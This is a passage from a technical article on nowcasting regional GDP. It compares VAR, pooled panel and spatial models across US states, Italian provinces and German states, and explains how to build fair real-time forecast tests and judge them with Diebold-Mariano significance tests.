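Their test is unusually realistic because it uses the data as they stood at the time. It covers 2007 to early 2024, excluding the last three quarters of 2020. The benchmark is a small mixed-frequency VAR for each state. It includes the state's own indicators, its GDP and US GDP, but has no links to other states and no adding-up constraint. The first three columns show nowcasts made at the end of each month of the target quarter, and the last two show estimates made after the quarter ended.

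| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | 1 month after | 2 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average RMSFE (percentage points) | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.48 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Relative RMSFE, average | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Relative RMSFE, Minnesota | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Relative RMSFE, Texas | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Relative RMSFE, California | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
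| Relative CRPS, average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The joint model had no advantage in typical error until the third month. Its error for US GDP fell from 1.40 to 1.00 points in the same month, so the improvement for the states probably came largely from the better estimate of the national total. The official US figure, published a month later, barely improved the state estimates further.

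Koop and colleagues' claim that their model is consistently more accurate from the third month on holds for the averages across states, but not for every state. The joint model's forecasts were worse at every stage for California, Texas, Florida and Nevada, and the first three are among the four largest state economies. The averages give every state equal weight, so the model would look less accurate if larger states counted for more.

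The joint model also has more national indicators than the benchmark, so links between states may explain only part of its lead. Since the test doesn't include an autoregression for comparison, it doesn't show how much either model improves on a simple forecast.

### When does pooling regions help?

A VAR allows every region to behave differently, while a panel regression assumes that they respond alike. That assumption is wrong to some degree, but it leaves far fewer coefficients to estimate.

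Suppose growth in region $i$ responds to an indicator with a coefficient $\beta_i$. The coefficients differ across $N$ regions with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The indicator has a variance of 1, the unexplained part of growth has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and there are $T$ periods. If the unexplained parts are unrelated across regions, the expected squared errors in the estimate of $\beta_i$ are roughly

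$$\text{separate: } \frac{\sigma^2}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled: } \tau^2\left(1-\frac1N\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{NT}$$

The separate estimate is right on average but noisy, while the pooled estimate has little noise but is biased for any region that differs from the average. Pooling is more accurate when $\tau^2 < \sigma^2/T$, that is, when the true differences between regions are smaller than the standard error of a single region's estimate.

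With 50 regions, $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 0.15$, the typical errors are:

| Periods | Separate | Pooled | Best mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 80 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Pooling helps with 20 annual figures but hurts with 80 quarterly ones, even though the regions are equally different in both cases. The best mix of the pooled estimate and the region's own estimate gives the region's own a weight of 31% with 20 periods and 64% with 80. The priors in the UK and US VARs pull coefficients towards zero rather than towards the average of the other regions.

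Shocks that hit every region at once, such as the 2009 recession, make pooling less effective than the formula implies, because averaging over regions does not remove them.

### One equation for 50 states

Fosten and Greenaway-McGrevy (2020), in *Panel Data Nowcasting*, tested pooling on GDP growth in the US states, measured from the same quarter a year earlier. Their simplest equation is

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma y_{i,t-1} + \beta_1x_{i,t} + \beta_2x_{i,t-1/3} + \beta_3x_{i,t-2/3} + u_{it}$$

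where $x$ is employment growth in each month of the quarter. Each state has its own intercept $\alpha_i$, called a fixed effect, and the other four coefficients are the same for all states.

Fixed effects bias the estimate of $\gamma$ in short samples. Estimating a state's intercept means subtracting its average growth, and that average contains the shocks in the equation's error term. In a panel where lagged growth is the only predictor, this lowers the estimate of $\gamma$ by about $(1+\gamma)/(T-1)$. With 24 quarters and a true value of 0.8, the estimate is about 0.08 too low, and adding more states does not reduce the bias. Fosten and Greenaway-McGrevy estimate the bias and correct for it.

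They forecast 25 quarters, from 2012 to early 2018, using revised data. They report mean squared errors over all states, shown in the table after conversion to RMSFEs relative to a separate AR(1) for each state. The forecasts are for the next quarter and the backcasts for the previous one.

| Model | Forecast | Nowcast | Backcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), pooled | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| With employment, separate for each state | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
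| With employment, pooled | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| With employment, pooled, average over several lag lengths | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Pooling cut the employment model's typical error by about 9% in each column, but the AR(1)'s by only 1% to 6%. This makes sense because the employment model has more coefficients to estimate. Without pooling, employment data were almost useless for forecasting, although they clearly contain information about GDP.

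When the first estimation sample was eight years instead of six, pooling no longer helped the AR(1). It still helped the employment model.

Some US states follow national growth much more closely than others. In the monthly estimates by Koop and colleagues, the correlation with US growth is 0.89 for Pennsylvania but only 0.06 for Alaska. Fosten and Greenaway-McGrevy therefore also tried pooling only similar states, grouped by location or industry. That usually made the backcasts worse. Grouping seven energy-producing states separately slightly improved their backcasts, but only in some versions of the model.

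Adding national GDP growth barely changed the backcasts and nowcasts and made the forecasts worse. This seems to contradict the results for the joint VAR, where better national estimates coincided with better state estimates. One possible reason is that state employment already captures much of the national cycle. Another is that the panel makes all states respond equally to national growth, although Alaska and Pennsylvania must respond differently.

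### Neighbouring provinces in Italy

A spatial panel also lets growth in one region depend on growth nearby. Billé, Tomelleri and Ravazzolo (2021), in *Forecasting Regional GDPs*, applied one to GVA per worker in 103 Italian provinces:

$$y_t = \rho Wy_t + \phi y_{t-1} + \gamma Wy_{t-1} + X_t\beta + \alpha + \delta_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ contains the values for all the provinces, and $Wy_t$ contains the average for each province's nearest neighbours. The predictors in $X_t$ are firm size, exports, imports and overnight stays by tourists. Each province has its own intercept in $\alpha$, and $\delta_t$ is an effect common to all provinces in a given year.

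Because neighbours affect each other in the same year, a shock to one region spreads to its neighbours and back. If two provinces are each other's only neighbour and $\rho = 0.4$, a shock that would raise the first province's output by 1% without spillovers raises it by 1.19%, and raises the second's by 0.48%.

The spatial model's one-year-ahead forecasts for 2009 to 2016 were on average 11% more accurate than those from a separate autoregression for each province. Panel models without the spatial terms were less accurate than the autoregressions, so in this case pooling the provinces did not improve the forecasts by itself. The spatial model's advantage was largest in the early years, when the samples were shortest, and the autoregressions were slightly better in the last two years. A random walk, which here forecasts zero growth, sometimes beat both, mainly where growth was negative or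 close to zero.

A forecaster working in real time would probably have been less accurate than Billé and colleagues. They used data up to the year before each target year, but Italy publishes provincial figures about two years late. They also chose predictors partly for their statistical significance over the full sample, which included the years they were forecasting.

### German states and the national forecast

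In 2007, Kholodilin, Kooths and Siliverstovs built a spatial panel model for the 16 German states. Its one-year-ahead forecasts were about 10% more accurate than those of an autoregression, and the researchers strongly recommended such models. Wenzel (2012) recounts in *Forecasting Regional Growth in Germany* that they changed their minds in 2008, after a naive forecast based only on the previous year's national growth had beaten their model.

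The autoregression was too easy to beat because, in Wenzel's data for 2000 to 2011, a state's growth in one year explained almost none of the variation in its growth the next year. Wenzel therefore added a tougher benchmark, which uses a published national forecast and the previous year's national growth to predict the same growth for every state.

His own model is a panel regression of state growth on the level and change of a business survey in each state, mostly run by chambers of commerce. These are the RMSFEs in percentage points for 2005 to 2011:

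| Model | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, pooled | 3.05 | 2.80 |
| National benchmark | 1.96 | 2.80 |
| January survey, common intercept | 1.90 | 3.25 |
| January survey, separate intercepts | 1.97 | 3.50 |
| April survey, common intercept | 1.71 | 3.12 |
| April survey, separate intercepts | 1.75 | 3.17 |

The January survey cuts the typical error by 38% relative to the autoregression and by 3% relative to the national benchmark. The April survey does better, but the national forecast was made at the start of the year, and one made in April would probably have been more accurate too.

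Wenzel then found that the surveys explained only 2% to 6% of the variation in the differences between state growth and national growth. He concludes that the surveys mainly capture the national trend, perhaps because they give more weight to large companies, which often do business well beyond their own state.

Separate intercepts made the forecasts slightly worse, which fits the formula for pooling. In a given year, a state's growth typically differed from national growth by about 1.2 points. A five-year average, the length of Wenzel's first estimation sample, is therefore off by about 0.5 points through chance alone. The states' average growth rates for 2000 to 2011 had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points, so a forecaster with five years of data is better off ignoring the differences between them.

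### How these models relate to factor models

The year effect $\delta_t$ in the Italian panel is a factor with a loading of 1 for every province. Wenzel's national benchmark also makes every state respond equally, but to observed national growth and a national forecast instead of an estimated factor. A factor model is more flexible than either because it can give Berlin a smaller loading than North Rhine-Westphalia. The spatial terms capture effects that one or two national factors would miss, such as a shock to a few neighbouring provinces. In the panel for the US states, each state's nowcast depends on its own employment and past growth, and the other states only help to estimate the coefficients.

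The VAR puts the fewest restrictions on how regions affect each other. With seven lags, a VAR for growth in the UK and its 12 regions has 13 × 13 × 7 = 1,183 coefficients, while a model with two factors has 26 loadings and 28 coefficients for the factors' own dynamics. The VAR can represent direct links between regions, such as one from Wales to the West Midlands, but the data must be good enough for those links to be detected. Koop and colleagues suggest that UK growth may act as a common factor in their VAR.

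None of these VAR and panel studies compares its model with a factor model on the same regions, so their gains don't show which approach is better. The closest evidence comes from *Incorporating short data into large mixed frequency VARs for regional nowcasting* (Koop et al., 2023), which combines the two. It extracted factors from short regional series, including turnover reported for value added tax, and added them to the UK VAR. The factors generally improved the nowcasts, but only before the UK's national output figure came out. Until then, they may have served mainly as an early estimate of national growth.

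## How should a forecasting test on regional data be built?

A fair test gives each model only the data a forecaster could have had at the time, and scores it against output figures that were not constructed using its predictors. Both conditions are hard to meet with regional data, because old versions of the figures are scarce and many quarterly regional series are themselves estimates.

### One forecast origin, step by step

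The forecast origin is the date on which the forecaster makes the forecast. Lehmann and Wohlrabe place it in the last month of each quarter. At the end of December 2009, their models for Saxony could use these data:

| Series | Publication delay | Latest quarter used |
|---|---|---|
| Saxon GDP | almost 3 months | Q3 2009 |
| Saxon construction orders and hours worked | 2.5 months | Q3 2009 |
| German industrial production | 1.5 months | Q3 2009 |
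| Business surveys, share prices | none | Q4 2009 |

German industrial production for October was already available by then, but the test rounds every publication delay up to a full quarter, so the models don't use it.

A one-quarter-ahead forecast from this origin should then go as follows:

1. Take the 28 quarters from the start of 2003 to the end of 2009, minus whatever is still unpublished.
2. Use only these data to choose the number of lags, extract any factors and estimate the coefficients.
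3. Put the latest values into the equation to forecast growth in the first quarter of 2010.
4. Compare the forecast with GDP for that quarter, which comes out in late June 2010.
5. Move to the end of March 2010 and start again.

The regression in step 2 has fewer than 28 observations because it can use only quarters whose growth was already known and whose predictors lie inside the window. It has 25 observations with one lag of growth, and 19 for a forecast four quarters ahead with four lags.

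Lehmann and Wohlrabe's description leaves some doubt about whether they estimated each forecast only from data available when it was made. They report 32 forecasts at every horizon, and the first is always for the first quarter of 2003. A four-quarter-ahead forecast for that quarter must date from March 2002, when at most 24 quarters of GDP could have been available. But they say the first estimation window covers 28 quarters and ends in December 2002. Either the early windows were shorter than stated, or the coefficients were estimated partly from growth figures that were not yet known. The effect is probably small, since the benchmark would have had the same advantage, but a list of exact dates would have resolved the doubt.

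The exact forecast date matters more with annual data. For their 2016 nowcasts, Barbaglia and colleagues use national data up to the fourth quarter of 2016 and regional data up to 2014. The last national figure comes out early in 2017, and they date the yearly regional release between 15 February and 31 March. So a forecaster would have had this combination of data for a few weeks at most. After that, the random walk benchmark could have used the regional figures for 2015. If half of a region's deviation from average growth carries over to the next year, a random walk from last year's growth has a typical error 18% smaller than one from growth two years ago. A test dated a few weeks later might therefore have shown a noticeably smaller gain over the benchmark.

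Fixed delays only approximate a real release calendar. US state employment figures usually come out after a month, but January's come out in March, together with February's, according to the St. Louis Fed's (2026) notes to FRED-SD, its database of past data releases for the US states. A test with a fixed one-month delay would give the model January's figures a month early every year.

### Rolling or expanding windows

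A rolling window drops the oldest period each time it adds a new one, so its length stays constant, while an expanding window keeps every period. The rolling window adapts faster if the economy changes, but its estimates are noisier.

Suppose growth depends on one indicator with a variance of 1, and the unexplained part of growth also has a variance of 1. There are 60 quarters of data, and the indicator's coefficient changed 28 quarters ago. These are the typical errors in the estimated coefficient:

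| Window | No change | Change of 0.2 | Change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling, 28 quarters | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Expanding, 60 quarters | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The rolling window is better only if the coefficient changed by more than about 0.26. That is a big change, because an indicator whose correlation with growth is 0.5 would have a coefficient of about 0.58 here, so its effect would have to fall by almost half. The example also favors the rolling window by starting it exactly when the coefficient changed.

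With 20 annual observations, dropping any is hard to justify unless the series has an obvious break, such as a change in how the statistical office measures output. With 60 quarters, the choice is less clear. Eickmeier and Ziegler's meta-analysis favoured rolling windows for factor models, but it covers national data, which usually go back further.

An expanding window makes a test's average error harder to interpret, because the later forecasts use more data than the earlier ones. In Henzel and colleagues' test for Saxony, the first forecast used 16 quarters of data and the last used 61. Their average error therefore combines the model's performance with very little data and its performance with a decent sample, and a forecaster today would care mostly about the second. It helps to plot the errors over time, or to run the test with both kinds of window, provided that the researcher reports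 both results.

### How future information leaks in

Even with the right origin and window, later data can enter through the preparation of the data or the choice of model.

| Step | How later data get in | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising | Means and standard deviations cover the full sample | Compute them inside each window |
| Seasonal adjustment | The filter averages over later years | Adjust the raw data again at every origin |
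| Factor extraction | The loadings reflect later correlations | Extract the factors again at every origin |
| Choice of predictors | The selection uses outcomes from the test period | Select inside each window |
| Number of factors | The researcher keeps the number with the best test score | Fix a rule beforehand, or use only errors known at the origin |

Standardising predictors with full-sample standard deviations can leak later data into a factor model's forecasts, because the weights in principal components depend on the scale of each series. In a simple regression, rescaling a predictor changes its coefficient but not the forecast. Suppose orders and employment both have a standard deviation of 1 in the estimation window and a correlation of 0.6, so they should get equal weights. Later, a recession makes orders swing so much that their standard deviation over the full sample is 2, while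 that of employment stays at 1. Dividing by the full-sample figures halves the size of orders inside the window. Orders then get less than a fifth of the weight of employment, years before the recession that caused this. The leak makes the test unrealistic, but it could easily make the forecasts worse rather than better.

Seasonal adjustment can also bring later data into a forecasting test, though less obviously. Lehmann and Wohlrabe use X-12-ARIMA, a standard program that estimates the normal seasonal pattern with moving averages. In the middle of a series, these averages include later years. A simplified version might average last year, this year and next year. If first-quarter output is 5% below trend in the first two years and 8% below it in the third because of a hard winter, the estimated seasonal effect for this year is 6% instead of 5%. This year's adjusted first-quarter output then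 looks about 1% stronger because of next year's weather.

Growth over the same quarter a year earlier needs no filter, so it avoids most of this. But the ifo Institute (2007), which produces the quarterly series for Saxony, warns that these rates can show turning points late. Repeating the adjustment at every forecast origin avoids that delay but takes more work.

Factors can leak future data into the test in two ways. Loadings estimated on the full sample reflect correlations that appeared only after the forecast origin, and a Kalman smoother run over the full sample uses data from the winter of 2008 to estimate the factor for the previous summer. Smoothing is fine as long as the data stop at the origin. Since a factor's sign is arbitrary and can flip from one origin to the next, the forecaster must also re-estimate the forecasting regression at each origin.

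Corona, López-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Predictive Power of Mexico’s Timely Economic Activity Indicator*, describe a way to select predictors without using outcomes from after the forecast origin. They forecast Mexico's monthly economic activity, partly with the LASSO. At each origin, they standardise the predictors using only the data up to that date. They then try the same 100 penalties on earlier stretches of those data and keep the one that forecast best.

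The number of factors is harder to set without hindsight when the data are annual. The European study chose it by test score, but even at the last nowcast, for 2021, a forecaster would have known the outcomes of only four earlier nowcasts. One could instead choose each country's number from the scores of the other 11 countries. With the published scores, this gives an average relative CRPS of about 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the original choice. This method still uses hindsight about the period, but not about the country being forecast.

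### Revisions and missing vintages

Statistical offices revise their estimates of regional output when they get new regional data, the national totals change or they adopt new methods. The revisions can be large. The official figure for Saxony's growth in 2006 was 4.0% when the ifo Institute calculated its first quarterly series in 2007, and 2.8% a year later.

Quarterly estimates can change even if the annual figure does not. Growth in Saxony for 2007 as a whole was 2.4% in both the 2008 and the 2009 versions of the series, but the quarters looked quite different:

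| Growth over a year earlier (%) | 2008 version | 2009 version |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2007 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Q2 2007 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Q3 2007 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Q4 2007 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Q1 2008 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

A forecast of 1.2% for the fourth quarter of 2007 would have been almost perfect when measured against the 2008 version of the data, but 0.8 percentage points too high when measured against the 2009 version.

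A real-time test needs every vintage, meaning the data as they stood on each past date. Regional vintages rarely exist, sometimes because the series had not yet been calculated. Saxony's quarterly series goes back to 1996 but was first calculated in 2007. The test by Lehmann and Wohlrabe starts in 2003, so more than half of its forecasts are dated before the series existed.

Revisions can even change the length of a series. After a general revision of the German accounts in 2014, the Saxon series started only in 2001 (ifo Institute, 2016). A forecaster in early 2016 therefore had 59 quarters of data, while a series starting in 1996 would have had 79. After the next general revision, the series went back to 1996 again (ifo Institute, 2020).

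US states are the main exception. *FRED-SD* (Bokun, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) provides monthly vintages of about 28 series per state. Most vintages of state GDP start in August 2016, so a real-time test can now cover about 40 quarters. The database contains GDP in current prices because the BEA changes the base year for real GDP about every five years. A test of real growth therefore also needs price data.

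Bokun and colleagues also used five models to forecast state labour-market series, once with the vintages and once with the final data. They describe the two sets of results as very different, and the most accurate model depended on which data were used. Their targets were not GDP, but the finding is still worrying for the many regional GDP studies that only have revised data.

A small example shows how revised data can flatter a model. Suppose growth and an indicator both have a variance of 1, and growth depends on the indicator with a coefficient of 0.8. With final data, the typical forecast error is 0.60. If the first published figures for the indicator contain extra noise with a variance of 0.25, the same equation has a typical error of

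$$\sqrt{0.36 + 0.8^2 \times 0.25} = 0.72$$

The relative RMSFE rises from 0.67 to 0.80 against a benchmark with an error of 0.90. Institutes rarely revise survey answers, so tests on final data tend to favour production and employment figures over surveys.

The researcher also has to decide whether to score forecasts against the first published figure or the revised one. In *Predicting Benchmarked US State Employment Data in Realtime*, Brave, Gascon and colleagues (2019) try to predict the revised figure, which makes sense for anyone who wants to know the true state of the economy. A forecaster whose clients will react to the next press release should use the first published figure. Either choice is defensible, but the researcher has to state which one they made.

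### The Chow-Lin method and circular targets

Saxony's statistical office publishes annual GDP, so the ifo Institute had to divide each year into quarters. It used a method by Gregory Chow and An-loh Lin, which assumes that output $y$ depends on a quarterly indicator $x$, such as turnover:

$$y_q = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_q + u_q$$

Quarterly output is unknown, but adding up four quarters gives an equation for annual output $Y$ that contains only known series:

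$$Y_a = 4\beta_0 + \beta_1 X_a + U_a$$

The researcher estimates the coefficients on annual data, applies them to each quarter's indicator, and spreads the difference between the official annual total and the sum of these quarterly estimates over the four quarters. The simplest version gives each quarter an equal share. The usual version assumes that errors persist from quarter to quarter, which avoids a jump every January.

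Suppose construction output is normally half of construction turnover, and the official total for the year turns out to be 402:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 150 | 210 | 240 | 220 | 820 |
| Half of turnover | 75 | 105 | 120 | 110 | 410 |
| Estimated output | 73 | 103 | 118 | 108 | 402 |

The ifo Institute did this for six sectors, with only 11 annual figures per sector at first. It used Saxon indicators where it could and German ones otherwise, then summed the sectors and added taxes on products minus subsidies. Baden-Württemberg's statistical office uses the same method. The series for Eastern Germany comes from a simpler method. If 18% of a year's manufacturing turnover falls in the first quarter, this method assigns 18% of the year's manufacturing output to that quarter.

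In the table, estimated output rises and falls exactly with turnover within the year, regardless of what builders actually produced. A forecaster who uses turnover to predict this series will find a strong relationship, mostly because the series was estimated from turnover. The problem is worst for nowcasts, because they use indicators from the same quarter as the target.

The annual total also brings later information into the quarterly estimates, as it did in Kyiv's interpolated series. The first-quarter estimate is 75 until the total is published and 73 afterwards, but a test on the finished series uses 73 even for forecasts dated before the total was published. This later information can improve the autoregressive benchmark's forecasts too.

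### Do related series still carry the problem?

Lehmann and Wohlrabe removed the indicators that went into their target series, such as construction turnover for Saxony and Baden-Württemberg. But their list of predictors still contains turnover in housing, industrial and public construction for both states. For Eastern Germany they removed hours worked but kept hours worked in the same three branches of construction.

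Predictors related to the removed series cause a problem only if they share its errors as well as true output, which makes them look better than they are. Suppose true output has a variance of 1 and three predictors each measure it with noise of variance 0.5. The researcher builds the target from one of them, turnover. The noise in hours worked has a correlation of 0.6 with the noise in turnover, perhaps because both come from the same firms' reports. The third predictor, a business survey, shares none of turnover's noise.

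| Predictor | Correlation with true output | Correlation with the constructed target |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Hours worked | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Business survey | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Turnover, hours and the survey are equally good predictors, but a test on the constructed target rates them very differently. Even with turnover removed, hours has an unfair lead over the survey.

The remaining turnover series hardly mattered in the results for Saxony, where only one of the 80 places in the four lists of best models went to a model that used one. However, hours worked in public construction appear in 14 of the 20 best models for forecasting two quarters ahead. Lehmann and Wohlrabe attribute this to the importance of construction in eastern Germany. Circularity is probably not the main reason, because these forecasts use hours from three quarters before the target, and shared reporting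 errors seldom last that long. Chance could also play a part.

The use of national data to build the Saxon series is a larger concern. Services without a suitable Saxon indicator make up about half of the state's output, and their quarterly pattern comes from German output in the same sectors. Lehmann and Wohlrabe left those German output series out of their predictors but kept German production, turnover and orders, which move closely with some of the excluded series. So a national indicator may predict Saxon growth partly because German data were used to estimate that growth.

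One check is to add up the quarterly forecasts and compare them with official annual growth, although a test from 2003 to 2010 covers only eight years. Another is to repeat the test on a target that someone else constructed from different indicators. *Quarterly GDP Estimates for the German States* (Lehmann and Wikman, 2025) provides quarterly estimates for all 16 states from 1995 to 2021. If the same predictors do well on both series, and the two series don't rely on the same indicators, circularity is a less likely explanation.

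### Which benchmark?

Each benchmark answers a different question, so a good test includes several:

| Benchmark | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| Average past growth | It can tell good periods from bad ones |
| Autoregression | Its indicators add to the region's own past |
| Published national forecast | It knows something about the region that the national forecast misses |

The published national forecast matters most for regional work, as Wenzel's results for the German states showed, but Lehmann and Wohlrabe do not include it. The general form of this benchmark is

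$$\hat y_{i,t+h} = \alpha_i + \beta_i\,\hat z_{t+h|t}$$

where $\hat z_{t+h|t}$ is the newest national forecast at the origin. The simplest version sets $\alpha_i = 0$ and $\beta_i = 1$, which gives every region the national growth rate and requires no estimation. With 20 or 30 observations, that is often a sensible choice.

The benchmark has to use the national forecast, not the national outcome, unless the outcome was already published when the forecast was made. Institutes publish national forecasts with a date and don't revise them afterwards, so there is a real-time record even where no regional vintages exist.

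### Should large regions count for more?

A test on many regions needs a way to summarise the results, and the choice can matter as much as the model. In this made-up country, the model does no better than the benchmark in the largest region but much better in the smallest:

| Region | Share of output | Model RMSFE | Benchmark RMSFE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 15% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
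| C | 5% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.40 |

The unweighted average of the three ratios is 0.72, and weighting them by output gives 0.93. Averaging the errors first and then dividing gives 0.56 without weights and 0.83 with them. The measured gain from the same forecasts therefore ranges from 7% to 44%, depending on the averaging method.

Weighting regions by output suits a finance ministry that wants to know how much of the country's economy it can forecast well, while equal weights suit a study of how often the method works. The study should also report results for each region, because a regional government can't tell from either average whether the model is useless in its own region.

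The weights should come from data available at the forecast origin. Barbaglia and colleagues use output shares from the full sample, which technically leaks later data into the forecasts. This is unlikely to matter much, because regional shares usually change slowly. Ireland could be an exception because of its multinationals.

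## Can a few dozen forecasts show which model is better?

A few dozen forecasts can usually show which model is better only if the difference is large. Lehmann and Wohlrabe had 32 forecasts for each horizon. With that many, a model may have to cut the benchmark's typical error by about 20% before a standard test can rule out luck, and many of the gains in the regional studies are smaller than that. Picking the best of many models makes luck a more likely explanation. Adding regions helps less than one would hope because the same shocks hit many regions at once.

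### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test of equal accuracy in 1995. It uses the difference between the two squared errors in each period:

$$d_t = e_{0,t}^2 - e_{1,t}^2$$

Here $e_{0,t}$ is the benchmark's error and $e_{1,t}$ the model's, so $d_t$ is positive whenever the model was closer. The average of these loss differences over $N$ forecasts is the gap between the two mean squared errors:

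$$\bar d = \text{RMSFE}_0^2 - \text{RMSFE}_1^2$$

If the loss differences are independent and have a standard deviation of $s$, their average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt N$. The test statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\sqrt N\,\bar d}{s}$$

When two forecasts are equally accurate, this statistic falls outside ±1.96 in only 5% of long tests, so a value beyond that counts as significant. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) points out that, apart from $\sqrt N$, the formula is the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare average returns with their variability. A small but regular gain in accuracy can therefore produce a higher statistic than a large, erratic one.

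The 1.96 threshold is too low for short tests because $s$ is itself an estimate. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a guide to software for these tests, describe the correction that David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed in 1997. It multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/N}{N}}$$

and takes the threshold from Student's t distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. At a horizon of one period, this gives the ordinary t-statistic, with $N-1$ instead of $N$ in the formula for the variance. At four periods and with 32 forecasts, it shrinks the statistic by 11%.

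In the earlier four-quarter example of relative RMSFE, the loss differences are 0.20, 0.12, 0.36 and 0.32. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.11, so the t-statistic is 4.5, well above the threshold of 3.18 for four forecasts. Four forecasts are enough here only because the invented model is more accurate in every quarter by a similar margin, which rarely happens with real models.

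### What 32 forecasts can detect

Suppose the benchmark has an RMSFE of 1.0, the model has one of 0.9, and the loss differences have a standard deviation of 1. The average loss difference is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. With 32 independent forecasts,

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{32} \times 0.19}{1} = 1.07$$

The 5% threshold is 2.04, so the 10% gain is far from significant. To reach the threshold, the average difference would have to be 2.04/√32 = 0.36, which means a relative RMSFE of √(1 − 0.36) = 0.80. The same calculation for other test lengths gives:

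| Forecasts | Threshold for t | Average difference needed | Relative RMSFE needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.57 | 1.05 | impossible |
| 16 | 2.13 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 2.04 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.98 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

With six forecasts, even a model that made no errors would not be significantly better than the benchmark, because the difference needed for significance is larger than the benchmark's whole mean squared error. Barbaglia and colleagues had six nowcasts per region and sensibly ran no significance tests.

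An insignificant result is weak evidence that two models are equally good. If the true relative RMSFE is 0.9, a test with 32 forecasts has about an 18% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require about 220 forecasts, or 55 years of quarterly forecasts.

Readers who see only the significant results from short tests will overestimate what the models can do. With 32 forecasts, a gain is significant only if the relative RMSFE is 0.80 or less, so a model whose true gain is 10% must appear to gain at least 20% to pass.

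Some significant results favour the wrong model, an error that *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) counts separately. In the example, this almost never happens if the true relative RMSFE is 0.9. But if it is 0.98, about 6% of tests are significant, and more than a quarter of those favour the benchmark.

All of these numbers depend on the standard deviation of 1. For normally distributed errors with standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ and a correlation of $\rho$, it is

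$$s = \sqrt{2\left(\sigma_0^4 + \sigma_1^4 - 2\rho^2\sigma_0^2\sigma_1^2\right)}$$

An $s$ of 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.84 between the two models' errors. With a correlation of 0.95, $s$ falls to 0.62 and the t-statistic for the same 10% gain rises to 1.7. With a correlation of 0.5, the t-statistic drops to 0.7. Short tests are thus better at comparing models that make similar errors, such as an autoregression with and without one factor, than models that have little in common.

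### Overlapping forecasts

The example also assumes that the loss differences are independent, which is rarely true for forecasts several quarters ahead because the periods they cover overlap. If a forecaster predicts growth over the next four quarters and makes a new forecast each quarter, a single shock will affect the errors of several forecasts in a row.

If each quarter's shock adds equally to the error, two consecutive forecasts share three of their four shocks, and their errors have a correlation of 0.75. For forecasts two and three quarters apart, the correlation is 0.5 and 0.25. The loss differences depend on squared errors, so with normal errors their correlations are the squares of these numbers: 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06. The variance of the average loss difference is then larger by a factor of about

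$$1 + 2\,(0.56 + 0.25 + 0.06) \approx 2.7$$

So 32 overlapping forecasts contain about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the t-statistic in the example falls from 1.07 to about 0.65. Overlap usually matters less if the target is growth in a single quarter, since older shocks tend to have less effect on it.

Diebold and Mariano's original test allows for overlap by replacing $s^2$ with the long-run variance

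$$\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\left(\hat\gamma_1 + \dots + \hat\gamma_{h-1}\right)$$

where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the estimated covariance between loss differences $j$ periods apart. The sum stops at $h-1$ because good forecasts made $h$ or more periods apart share no shocks. Publication delays lengthen the overlap. When Lehmann and Wohlrabe forecast one quarter ahead, GDP for the current quarter is also unknown, so even those errors can share a shock with their neighbours. For the test, their horizons of one to four quarters are really two to five.

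### Fixed-smoothing tests

The covariances are hard to estimate from a few dozen forecasts. Errors in them can make the estimated long-run variance negative. More often they make it too small, so the test rejects equal accuracy too often. Shin and Schor simulated 75 forecasts from equally accurate models. At a horizon of 12 periods, the original test rejected equal accuracy 16% of the time instead of 5%, and the corrected version did so 11% of the time. At a horizon of one period, both rates were close to 5%.

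Fixed-smoothing methods raise the threshold to allow for a rough variance estimate. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) analyses one version, which estimates the variance from the slowest few cycles in the loss differences. With 32 forecasts, a common choice is three cycles, which last 32, 16 and about 11 quarters. Each cycle has a sine part and a cosine part, which count as two independent pieces of information about the variance. The statistic therefore has six degrees of freedom, and its threshold is 2.45.

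In the invented example, this would lower the relative RMSFE needed for significance from 0.80 to about 0.75, a moderately stricter requirement that protects against false findings. In Shin and Schor's simulation, another fixed-smoothing test rejected a true hypothesis 5% of the time at the 12-period horizon, which is the intended rate.

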